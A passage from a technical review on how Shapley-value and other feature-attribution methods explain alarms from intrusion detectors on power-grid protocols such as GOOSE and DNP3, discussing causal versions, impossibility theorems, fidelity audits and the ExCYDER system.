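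They object to marginal values because the detector was not trained on spliced records, so its scores on them may be close to arbitrary. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real records but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanation does not reveal the discrimination.

Some of their objections apply whichever values one chooses. Credits explain why a score differs from the average score, which may be one that no record gets. In the example, the average is 0.1, but every window scores either 0 or 1. Additive credits also describe a model poorly when its features act together. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all of them receive the same credit, even if one has an extreme value and the others are ordinary.

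### A choice that depends on what one wants to know

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is wrong and that the two suit different purposes. They support this with one experiment for each.

In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by credit, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded the change in predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. Some of the top features in the conditional ranking were ones the model hardly used, so changing them had little effect.

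In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit then found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, however many top-ranked genes were counted. Marginal credit did better when they switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Switching models took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

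The first experiment favours marginal values almost by design, since it changes a model's inputs and measures its output. That matches what an engineer needs when debugging a detector. The second experiment resembles an operator's problem less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response from the genes, so the features caused the outcome. In an intrusion, the features are effects of the intruder's action, which causes the counter to jump and the burst to follow. Conditional values can therefore spread credit for an alarm over all the symptoms that usually occur together, so the operator has no reason to think the highest-ranked symptom came first.

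Researchers have not settled on one kind of Shapley value in practice either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that much recent work on methods has adopted marginal values because of their causal interpretation, but it develops statistical guarantees for conditional values.

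### Adding the arrow from jump to burst

Marginal and conditional values have no place for the fact that the jump causes the burst and not the reverse. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put it in by moving the intervention out of the software and into the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The formula looks the same as that of Janzing and colleagues, but here X stands for the real features, so setting one of them can change others. If somebody made the state number jump, the publisher would send a burst. For the burst detector, v(J) is therefore 1, and v(R) = 1 as always, so each feature gets 0.45. For the jump detector, we find v(R) by forcing a burst. Flooding the network with repeats does not raise the state number, so J stays at its usual 10 percent and v(R) = 0.1. Since v(J) = 1, the jump gets ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.9 and the burst gets 0.

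Heskes and colleagues also divide each feature's credit into a direct effect, from the feature's own input to the score, and an indirect effect, from the changes it causes in other features. The jump's credit of 0.45 in the burst detector is entirely indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so they miss any cause that acts only through other features.

Frye and colleagues instead use the causal arrow to restrict which orders of arrival are averaged, giving up the symmetry axiom. In the "distal" version, which favours root causes, every known cause must arrive before its effects. In the example, this permits only one order, the jump followed by the burst. The jump gets v(J) − v(∅) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the burst gets v(J,R) − v(J) = 0, for both detectors. These values are the same whether v is conditional or causal, since the two give the same credits under this ordering when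 the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes, as Heskes and colleagues prove and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) repeats. A "proximate" version puts effects first, and with conditional v it would give the burst 0.9 and the jump 0, again for both detectors.

| Version | Burst detector: credit of (J, R) | Jump detector: credit of (J, R) |
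|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Causal | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.9, 0) |
| Asymmetric, causes first | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |

The last row puts the jump first whichever detector is installed, because the user declared in advance that jumps precede bursts. An operator who wants the earliest event in the chain might choose this row, but much of what it shows is the user's own assumption.

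With richer data, the causal versions do add information. In the census experiment of Frye and colleagues, a neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which come later in the causal order. It accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 percent accuracy.

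Heskes and colleagues compared two days of bicycle rentals in Washington, one in October and one in December, with nearly the same temperature (about 13 °C) and predicted number of rentals. Marginal values explained both days by temperature in almost the same way. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, which makes sense because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. A grid operator could use a similar distinction, such as between a high current and one that is high for the time of day.

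### What the causal versions cost

These gains all depend on the arrows being right, and an engineer could reasonably object to the one from jump to burst. The relay's software registers a change of state, then raises the counter and starts the burst, so the jump and the burst might be separate effects of a common cause. If so, forcing the counter up would not produce a burst, v(J) for the burst detector would fall back to 0.1, and the causal credits would change from (0.45, 0.45) to (0, 0.9). Collecting more normal traffic in which J and R always coincide would not show which diagram is right, because both fit it equally well.

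Heskes and colleagues prove a general version of this. Causal values equal marginal values if all the dependence among the features comes from hidden common causes, and conditional values if it all comes from features that influence one another in both directions. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional credit as a statement about the grid is therefore making one of these two assumptions, probably without intending to. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attribution methods in general are causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state and data satisfy even more rarely.

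Their method doesn't need a complete causal graph. The user puts groups of features in a rough causal order, such as "season before weather", and says whether the features within each group share a hidden cause or affect each other. A utility could probably do this for protocol features, since the standard specifies how the counters behave. It would be much harder for measurements from a whole network, where a change at one substation affects voltages and currents at many others.

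A further weakness of asymmetric values is that they depend on how much the user claims to know, which Kumar and colleagues also regard as a significant limitation. For example, a detector might score 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, each with a probability of one half. For an alarm with a score of 1, the symmetric credits are 0.25 each. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal link of zero strength, the asymmetric credits become 0 and 0.5, even though the data and the detector are unchanged. Symmetric causal values stay at 0.25 each.

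### The intruder is not one of the players

All of these versions compute credit from at most four things: the detector f, the alarm's feature values x, the background data B and, for the causal kinds, a graph G of how the features affect one another. As a formula,

credit = A(f, x, B, G)

A genuine short circuit and a careful masquerade both give J = 1 and R = 1. The detector, background and graph are also the same in both cases. Since A receives nothing that distinguishes the fault from the forgery, any choice of A must return the same credits for both.

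Efficiency requires the credits for J and R to sum to 0.9, so nothing remains for an outside cause. Adding the intruder to the causal graph as a hidden cause of both features might change how J and R share the 0.9, but the intruder would still get no credit, because it has no value in the record.

The problem remains even when the traffic is plainly abnormal. Suppose a third detector scores 1 when J and R disagree and 0 when they agree, so it never fires on normal traffic. It fires on a window with a jump and no burst. A careless forger may have sent a single message with a raised state number, or a relay may have reported a real event while an attacker dropped the repeats on the way. The two attacks produce identical windows, although the forger manipulated the state number and the other attacker manipulated the burst.

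| Version | Credit of the jump | Credit of the missing burst |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0 | 1 |

The marginal row gives more credit to the jump because jumps are rare in the background, so combining a known jump with a random background window produces a mismatch 90 percent of the time. The causes-first row gives more credit to the burst because a jump should have produced one. Marginal values therefore identify the manipulated feature if the message was forged, and causes-first values identify it if somebody suppressed the repeats. An operator has no grounds for preferring either row without other evidence about which attack took place.

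Better evidence requires a new measurement. A line current that rose just before the trip would point to a real fault, and a failed authentication check would point to a forgery. Once the detector receives such a measurement, x differs between the two cases, so the credits can differ too. The credits will then go to the current or the failed check, and someone still has to work out what that evidence implies.

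Adding inputs can also give credit to ones that have nothing to do with the attack. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that credit "suppressor" variables, which are inputs with no statistical relation to the target that help a model cancel noise in other inputs. Suppose a detector subtracts a reading of the ordinary load from a feeder's current to isolate what an attack has added. Relative to their averages, the attack adds 1 and the load is at −3, so the current reads −2 and the score is −2 − (−3) = 1. The marginal credits are −2 for the current and +3 for the load reading. The load reading therefore gets the most credit, although the attacker never touched it and it is no different during attacks than at other times.

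### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Credits have a proven limit even for someone who cares only about the detector. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for methods that are "complete" and "linear", inferring how a model behaves from its credits can be no better than random guessing. These properties correspond to Shapley's efficiency and additivity, and SHAP has both.

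A feature's Shapley credit does not determine how a model's output responds when the feature changes, even if the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is 0 and its output at x = 1 is 2. With only one feature, completeness requires the credit to equal the difference, which is 2. The model g(x) = 2x has the same average and the same output at x = 1, so its credit there is also 2. But if x rises slightly above 1, g increases and f decreases. Any rule that predicts the response from the credit alone must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong for at least one. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up the effects of several features.

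The theorem assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to change near the alarm without changing the baseline average, as neural networks easily are. It also assumes that the question is what happens when a feature changes by some definite amount around its present value. If the model is known to be linear, the credits do determine how it responds, provided that the feature differs from its average. Gradients, which measure a model's slope at a point, remain reliable for very small changes. The theorem shows that credits can fail, but not how often they do for detectors that people actually train. Some later summaries overstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

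Under the theorem, an engineer can still choose a precise question about the detector and answer it by running the detector repeatedly. To find out which feature one of the two detectors uses, the engineer can feed it a jump without a burst, then a burst without a jump. The burst detector outputs 0 and then 1, while the jump detector outputs 1 and then 0, so two runs are enough. These are again windows that normal traffic never contains, but that is harmless here because the question is only about the program.

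Caraker and colleagues prove a different result, about rankings of features by their overall importance in a trained model. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the particular model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. They checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean. For example, if J and R always coincide in the training data, the data give no reason to prefer the burst detector to the jump detector, so which one the utility gets may depend on the random seed. A faithful ranking then puts R first after one training run and J first after another. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

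Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the credits. With equal numbers of burst and jump detectors, the marginal average is 0.45 for each feature. This tie is stable because it no longer describes any single detector. But a utility's alarms come from one detector, and the average over 25 others may not explain why that detector raised an alarm.

### When credit and causal influence must agree

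Whether credit and causal influence agree depends partly on what "influence" means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant, and show that these definitions can disagree when features depend on one another. In the burst detector, for example, the jump is functionally irrelevant because the detector never reads it. It is also irrelevant to prediction, because dropping it doesn't reduce accuracy as long as R is available. But it may still be statistically related to attacks, and on the grid it causes the burst that sets off the alarm.

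It is fairly easy to make Shapley credit agree with a feature's influence on the detector's score. If the detector never reads a feature, the feature's marginal credit is zero. If the graph is correct, a feature's causal credit is zero when it affects the score neither directly nor through other features, whatever values those other features are set to. The condition on the other features' values is necessary. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. In the earlier detector that fires when exactly one of two features is present, each feature meets this definition when considered alone, yet each has a credit of 0.25.

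Conversely, a feature with zero credit may still have influence. In a linear model, a feature whose value equals its average gets zero marginal credit, however large its coefficient. In more complicated models, positive and negative contributions can cancel across the orders of arrival.

Influence on the real world requires more. Let Y be the real outcome of interest. The detector's score must match what would happen to Y if someone set the features:

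f(x) = E[Y | do(X = x)]

Training usually gives an estimate of E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among records that look like x. This equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if we set the features to x, when the features come before the outcome and no hidden cause affects both. Those conditions could hold when Y is "the breaker opens" and the features include the command to open it. When Y is "an intruder is on the network", the features are consequences of Y, and changing their values would not add or remove an intruder. Each of these features has zero causal effect on the intrusion, so any nonzero Shapley credit is wrong as a measure of that effect.

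All four versions give the same credits when the features are independent and don't influence one another, and the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Each feature then adds the same amount in every order. If only the last condition fails, marginal, conditional and causal values still agree, but asymmetric values may differ.

GOOSE features fail this test badly. Treating linked features as one player, as ShaTS does, can sometimes restore the agreement. If the jump and the burst form a single group called "change of state", the group gets a credit of 0.9 for both detectors under every version. The operator can no longer rank the jump against the burst, but the data could not support that ranking anyway. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors. Independent groups are harder to find on a grid than in this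 example, because a single short circuit can change the messages of every relay that detects it.

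## Audits: whether an explanation reports the detector faithfully

The top feature leads an operator to the cause only if the attacker's change affected the detector's score and the explanation identifies what affected it. If a forged stNum raised the score but the explanation attributes the increase to packet length, the operator starts in the wrong place even though the detector worked. An explanation therefore needs fidelity, meaning that it describes the detector accurately, before it can serve as evidence about the grid, because otherwise it can identify the manipulated feature only by luck.

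### How auditors test fidelity

The most direct test is to replace a feature's value with an ordinary one, run the detector again and check whether the score falls furthest for the features with the most credit. In the earlier toy example, the jump, the burst and the unfamiliar sender had credits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Replacing them one at a time lowers the score by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The correlation between the credits and the falls is only 0.93, even though these are exact Shapley values. The test measures each feature's effect only with all the others present, so a correlation somewhat below 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is bad.

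Some auditors also retrain the detector without the feature, which tests whether the other features can replace it. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained detectors on traffic from a testbed of 105 internet-connected devices. One used XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, and its built-in importance measure put most of the weight on a single feature called Number. When Tolay retrained it without Number, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms where 1 is perfect, went from 0.985597 to 0.985574. The other features evidently held almost the same information. The original detector may still have depended heavily on Number, so retraining cannot show whether an explanation that credits Number is faithful.

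Repeating the run shows how much random sampling affects the list. A common measure is overlap, the number of features in both top lists divided by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Methods without random sampling always score 1, even if their lists don't reflect how the detector works.

Auditors also make small changes to a record to see whether the credits shift when the detector's verdict stays the same. They then compare the lists that different explanation methods produce for the same detector.

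### Records that no network could produce

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the main alternative to SHAP, also runs the detector on records that never occurred. It generates random variations of the alarm, scores them with the detector and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights serve as the credits.

Many of the records that SHAP and LIME give the detector are impossible. The transport protocol TCP has flags such as SYN, which opens a connection, but UDP has none. If SHAP takes the protocol from a UDP alarm and the flag count from a TCP background record, the detector scores UDP traffic with TCP flags. LIME can generate a flow whose shortest packet is longer than its longest one.

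In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud and colleagues give rules that exclude impossible traffic records. Some rules limit single values (durations cannot be negative), and some constrain the order of values (the maximum is at least the mean, which is at least the minimum). Others set TCP flags to zero for non-TCP traffic or recompute features derived from others, such as a range.

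They then prove that if two detectors give the same outputs on every rule-obeying record, an explanation method that queries only such records must produce the same explanation for both. In the proof, the method's first query is the same for both detectors and returns the same output, so its second query is also the same, and so on to the end of the run. If the method also uses the detectors' slopes, those must match too. The guarantee no longer holds once the method queries a rule-breaking record and the output affects the credits. For example, the burst detector and the jump detector agree on every window found in normal traffic, but their marginal credits are opposite.

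The theorem guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since software that ignored the detector and always printed the same list would satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that the message that set off the alarm obeys the rules. On the grid, a careless forgery often breaks them, for instance by pairing a new stNum with an sqNum that doesn't restart at zero. A routine that repaired the counters before every query would remove the fault that set off the alarm, so the detector would score a corrected message instead of the forged one. A GOOSE version would need to repair the combinations that the software generates while leaving the attacker's violations unchanged.

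### Results with and without the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of their rules on four public datasets of ordinary computer-network traffic. They trained neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost detectors. They explained all three with SHAP and LIME, and the neural networks also with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which use the model's internal calculations. They tested an ordinary and a protocol-aware version of each method. Protocol-aware LIME picks a protocol, draws the categories and flags from training records with that protocol, varies the continuous features and then repairs any broken rules.

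Ordinary LIME looked perfectly repeatable in six of the 12 combinations of dataset and detector, all on the same two datasets. Protocol-aware LIME had a mean overlap of only 0.575 in those six, so the perfect scores depended on how LIME generated its variations. In the other six, protocol-aware LIME was more repeatable, with a mean overlap of 0.58 against 0.31 for ordinary LIME. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair together, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. They also did not count how many of ordinary LIME's queries broke a rule.

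For fidelity, they replaced the top features with their average values and correlated the credits with the resulting falls in score. These are the means over the four datasets:

| Detector and method | Ordinary | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 |
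| XGBoost, LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 |

We can't tell from the first row how much impossible records harm SHAP, because the repairs apply only to KernelSHAP and the paper doesn't state which version of SHAP explained which detector. For the neural networks, perhaps only the background data changed. For XGBoost, the time per explanation rose from 0.1 milliseconds to about 2 seconds, which would fit a switch from TreeSHAP to KernelSHAP. If so, the gain from 0.58 to 0.71 may be partly due to the different software.

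Protocol-aware LIME's score of −0.07 is a poor result: features with more credit tended to move the neural network's score slightly less. However, the test may favour ordinary LIME, because replacing features with averages can produce impossible records. Ordinary LIME fits its weights to such records, while protocol-aware LIME avoids them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to show that a fidelity score that uses rule-breaking replacements can differ between two detectors that agree on every rule-obeying record.

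### When two methods explain the same detector

On one of the datasets, the LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network had a rank correlation of −0.137, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. An operator who switched from one method to the other would therefore get an essentially unrelated list.

LIME and SHAP can list different features for the same alarm and both be correct, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score responds to changes around the alarm, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the alarm's score and the background's among the features. Marginal and conditional Shapley values can likewise differ and both be correct.

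Agreement was also low overall. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of detector-method combinations on each dataset and found average rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.31. Many of these pairs involve different detectors, which may actually use different features. Protocol-aware versions agreed with one another more than ordinary ones did (0.37 against 0.22), partly because protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure from the same reference record. The rankings from these two methods correlated above 0.91 on three of the datasets. Methods that share a reference can share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

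### Small changes that leave the verdict alone

A useful stability test changes a record without changing the detector's verdict, because the explanation ought to change if the verdict does. Tolay took 100 records, half of them attacks, and shifted nine traffic statistics by amounts on the order of 1 percent of each one's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). He kept only the changes that preserved the verdict and moved the detector's attack probability by at most 0.05.

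TreeSHAP's top-five feature lists before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a single decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In the median XGBoost comparison, one of the five features was replaced. Doubling the size of the changes lowered XGBoost's mean overlap to 0.75. XGBoost also had the highest F1 score, by a narrow margin, so choosing a detector by F1 alone would have given operators the least stable lists. For all three detectors, the sizes of the credits shifted more on attack records, which are the ones operators need explained, than on normal records.

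Some of this instability may come from the detector. A tiny change can move a value across a decision tree's threshold, so that the tree produces the same classification by a different path. An exact method should then assign different credit to the features. The test can also create impossible records. In a flood of identical packets, the minimum, average and maximum lengths are equal, and shifting each one separately will usually put them out of order.

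It would also miss much of what matters in GOOSE traffic. Tolay left out flags and counts because they cannot change by 1 percent, but a masquerade attack consists largely of a changed breaker status and two changed counters.

### Features that guarantee the verdict

Another group of researchers argues that Shapley values fail even when computed exactly. They define relevance logically. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the detector's verdict, whatever the other features are. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

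In the toy example, the jump and the unfamiliar sender together guarantee the alarm, and no other minimal set does. The burst is irrelevant to the verdict, but its Shapley value is 0.2. Here the mismatch arises only because SHAP divided the score rather than the verdict. If it divides the verdict (1 for an alarm, 0 for none), the jump and the sender get 0.5 each and the burst gets 0.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a case that this change doesn't fix. In grid terms, its detector has four yes-or-no inputs and sounds an alarm if the substation is not in maintenance mode and exactly one of three checks fails. When the substation is not in maintenance mode and all three checks pass, there is no alarm. The passed checks guarantee this verdict in either mode, so the mode is irrelevant. But 3 of the 16 possible input combinations cause an alarm, and all 3 are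 among the 8 without maintenance. Fixing the mode at "not in maintenance" therefore raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The mode gets a Shapley value of 0.172 and each check gets −0.120, so the irrelevant input has the largest value in absolute size.

Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but how often depends on whether one counts detectors or records. Marques-Silva and Huang examined every possible detector with four yes-or-no inputs, except the two that always give the same answer. An irrelevant feature received the most credit for at least one record in 1.9 percent of the detectors, and for 0.16 percent of all records. It outranked at least one relevant feature for at least one record in 62 percent of the detectors, and for 10 percent of all records. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur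 with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found them in 19.7 and 16.8 percent of the possible records for two published decision trees. These percentages don't transfer to GOOSE traffic because the calculations treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of that traffic.

Huang and Marques-Silva also answer objections to their criticism. One is that relevance and Shapley credit measure different things, so a mismatch is no error. They reply that flipping the verdict with as few changes as possible never requires changing an irrelevant feature, so giving such a feature credit misleads people. Another objection is that other definitions of the Shapley value exist. They answer that their first experiments with baseline versions showed even more problems. A third is that their examples are artificial.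 They respond by pointing to the published trees and add that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory.

The objection about different measures seems right but incomplete. In the maintenance example, knowing the mode does raise the output by 0.172 on average. But an operator who sees a ranked list is likely to mistake the largest credit for the main reason for this particular verdict.

### SHAP and a logic-based method on 5G alarms

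In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) applied their logic-based method, VoTE-XAI, to real detectors. It starts with all of an alarm's features and goes through them one at a time, dropping one only if the remaining values still guarantee the verdict. They trained XGBoost detectors on three datasets of attacks on 5G mobile networks, with 92, 478 and 83 features, and explained 268 correctly detected attacks with both VoTE-XAI and TreeSHAP.

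VoTE-XAI listed fewer features than SHAP: 6 to 15 against 20 to 25 on the first dataset, 27 to 41 against 59 to 90 on the second, and 4 to 6 against 16 to 20 on the third. The SHAP lists included every feature with positive credit, however small, so a cut-off would have narrowed the gap. One VoTE-XAI explanation took about 2 milliseconds, and one SHAP explanation took about 30. Finding every minimal set for an alarm took VoTE-XAI much longer, up to 9 seconds on the first dataset. With 478 features, it took about 17 hours per type of attack, and the researchers set a one-hour limit.

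They also report that VoTE-XAI was more stable than SHAP across alarms of the same type, but they measured the two methods differently. For VoTE-XAI they counted how often a feature appeared, and for SHAP they measured how much its credit varied. In one kind of flood, SHAP's credit for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, which they count as unstable. But the credit was positive in every alarm, so the feature would have scored 100 percent by the measure used for VoTE-XAI.

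The disagreement between SHAP and VoTE-XAI over which features matter is harder to dismiss. The time-to-live value on packets returning from the destination appeared in 83 to 99 percent of VoTE-XAI's explanations for several attacks, but its average SHAP credit was zero for most of those attacks. VoTE-XAI's explanations included all of SHAP's top features, partly because VoTE-XAI pooled all the minimal feature sets for each alarm, often hundreds, and a feature needed to be in only some of them to appear.

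VoTE-XAI has its own problem with impossible records, because its guarantee must hold for every combination of values. If a GOOSE detector requires both a jump and a burst to raise an alarm, a logical explanation has to list both, even though either one implies the other in normal traffic. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also point out that a "logically correct" explanation is correct about what the detector classifies as an attack.

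### Faithful explanations of the wrong feature

In the first 5G dataset, both methods highlighted the same feature, a flow sequence number called Seq. It had the highest average SHAP credit across the attack types, and for all but one type it appeared in every minimal explanation, so the detector very probably uses it. But if Seq is a running count that the capture software keeps, and the researchers who made the dataset recorded each attack in one block, the detector may have learned when the attacks took place rather than what they look like. Seq would then be a shortcut feature, one that separates attacks from normal traffic only because of how the data were made.

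Tolay's Number feature raises the same suspicion. Its median is 10 for normal traffic and 100 for attacks, and such round figures look more like a recording setting than a property of attacks. Tolay concludes only that the evidence neither proves nor rules out label leakage. If the feature does leak the label, a perfectly faithful explanation would rank it first and pass every test of removal, repetition and stability. An engineer could use that ranking to find and fix the flaw in the data, but it would give an operator nothing to investigate.

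El-Mahmoud and colleagues also altered records using a standard technique for evading neural networks, then measured how much each method's top three features overlapped with the altered ones. The result suggests how much a method's fidelity to the detector can differ from its success at finding the altered feature.

| Method, on neural networks | Fidelity score | Overlap of top three with altered features |
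|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.000 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 0.62 | 0.122 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.200 |
| Protocol-aware LIME | −0.07 | 0.384 |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and the evasion technique normally shifts almost every feature a little, so the overlaps depend on which shifts count as alterations. Still, the method with the best fidelity score never had an altered feature in its top three.

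None of these audits used grid traffic. Their data come from office-style networks, internet-connected devices and 5G systems, where the features are mostly flow statistics and the attacks are often floods or scans. The theorem would apply to GOOSE, DNP3 or IEC 104 once someone wrote down the protocol's rules, but the overlaps and correlations would have to be remeasured. GOOSE has stricter links between its fields than most internet traffic, so random splicing would probably produce impossible messages more often.

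## Demonstrations on GOOSE, DNP3 and IEC 104 traffic

Researchers who explained alarms on grid-specific protocols mostly set out to show that a system worked. They planted or simulated the attacks themselves, or used data from others who had, so they could usually have found out which field or message the attacker changed. Hardly any of them compared that field or message with the feature ranked highest in the explanation.

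### What its users want from SHAP

With only an anomaly score, an operator must work out whether the trouble lies in the communications, a controller, corrupted data, misuse of the protocol or stress on the physical system. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, describes this problem and how a list of features could speed up triage, the job of deciding which alarms to handle first and who should handle them. Alberto and colleagues also want to file SHAP results with the logs of each alarm and countermeasure, for later review and as evidence for the European Union's transparency rules on high-risk AI.

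Zografopoulos and colleagues propose that an event is probably a cyber one if most of the credit goes to communication timing and protocol features, and that its cause is probably a disturbance or a physically implausible response if most goes to physical variables. They say that high credit for both kinds of feature suggests a combined event and can support root-cause reasoning.

The report gives no experiment to support this reading, and an earlier part of it gives counterexamples. A genuine disturbance can cause traffic bursts, repeated control attempts and odd timing, which a monitoring system may mistake for an attack. When a detector on a GOOSE network flags the burst after a short circuit, the Shapley values will credit timing and protocol features, and an operator who follows the proposed reading will mistake the fault for a cyber event. Conversely, an attacker who forges a voltage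 in a well-formed message may leave the voltage as the only abnormal feature, and the operator will mistake the attack for a disturbance. The Shapley values show which columns of the data looked abnormal, which may help a control room decide whether to phone a network engineer or a protection engineer, but can also lead it to phone the wrong one.

The report also argues that the most telling anomalies are mismatches, such as a valid command followed by an implausible physical response. Shapley values don't reliably give high credit to both sides of a mismatch, because marginal credit can go mostly to the rarer value, as it did in the earlier example of a jump without a burst. A mismatch between a rare command and an ordinary current reading could therefore look almost entirely like a cyber anomaly.

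### ExCYDER and its check on the explanation

*Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) presents ExCYDER, a system that tries to verify each explanation before an analyst sees it. It monitors the DNP3 traffic of solar inverters, batteries and similar equipment. Its detector is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, much as XGBoost does. The data come from Iowa State University and contain normal traffic and five kinds of attack, including floods, scans and replays. In an earlier evaluation by the same team, the detector missed 0.51 percent of attacks.

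For the demonstration, three simulated devices replayed 250 labelled records over seven minutes, 121 of them malicious. Computing the SHAP credits took 14.5 milliseconds per alert on average. Once a minute, the alerts went to a second stage, which compares the credits with the model's decision rule, the chain of threshold tests that leads to the verdict. The comparison has three parts:

- Overlap measures how many features appear both in the rule and near the top of the SHAP list.
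- Direction measures whether the sign of each credit fits the rule's "above" or "below".
- Coverage measures how much of the SHAP credit belongs to the shared features.

The system verifies alerts that score above 50 percent and flags the rest for an analyst. The average score was 44.6 percent, and the system verified 54.5 percent of the alerts. If that share refers to the 121 malicious records, as the arithmetic suggests, 66 alerts passed and 55 failed. The 55 must then have averaged about 38 percent or less, since every verified alert scored above 50.

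The team's later system, CyTReX, uses an adapted version of the score, for which Popoola and colleagues give the weights:

S = 0.45 · O + 0.10 · D + 0.45 · C

O, D and C stand for overlap, direction and coverage. The score is still 0.9 if the rule and the credits involve exactly the same features but differ, for every feature, on whether it makes an attack more or less likely. A high score therefore means mainly that the rule and the credits involve the same features.

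Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanation had identified the cause. Suppose a detector has a single rule, which raises an alarm when the initial TCP window exceeds 30,000 bytes. The window is the amount of data a computer is ready to receive when it opens a connection, and it depends largely on the operating system. Suppose also that the researchers launched every training attack from a laptop with a window of 64,240 bytes, while the real control computer uses 8,192. The rule tests only the window, so the window gets all the SHAP credit, the directions match, and the score is 100 percent. But the detector has only learned to recognise the laptop. It will flag a harmless test message from that laptop and miss an intruder who has taken over the control computer.

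The two descriptions agree because both come from the same model. Their agreement can suggest that each is faithful to the model, but neither contains information about the grid that the model lacks.

A low score is also hard to interpret. LightGBM's output is a sum over many trees, and a short rule can include only a few of the features that contributed. An alert may therefore fail verification because the rule is a poor summary, even if the output and the Shapley values are both correct. This matters if analysts start to treat unverified alerts as probably false, because on the reading above, all 55 of them were real attacks.

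### Do the leading features rule out spurious correlation?

In ExCYDER, the features with the most credit were the initial TCP window, the destination port and the rate of return packets. This list does not support Popoola and colleagues' conclusion that the model captures "meaningful traffic behaviors rather than relying on spurious correlations", because it would look much the same if the model did rely on spurious correlations.

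The packet rate is a plausible sign of a flood, and the destination port is a plausible sign of a scan, which tries many ports. A replayed DNP3 message, however, normally goes to the same port as a genuine one, so if the port helps to identify replays, it may do so only because of how they were recorded. The window could identify the laptop that launched the attacks rather than the attacks themselves. Testing these possibilities would require attacks launched from a different computer, or a detector retrained without the window and the port, and the study has neither.

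ExCYDER used attacks of known type but did not compare the Shapley values with any manipulated field. There would have been little to compare for replay attacks, because an attacker can resend a genuine message without changing any of its fields.

### A clearer case of shortcut features

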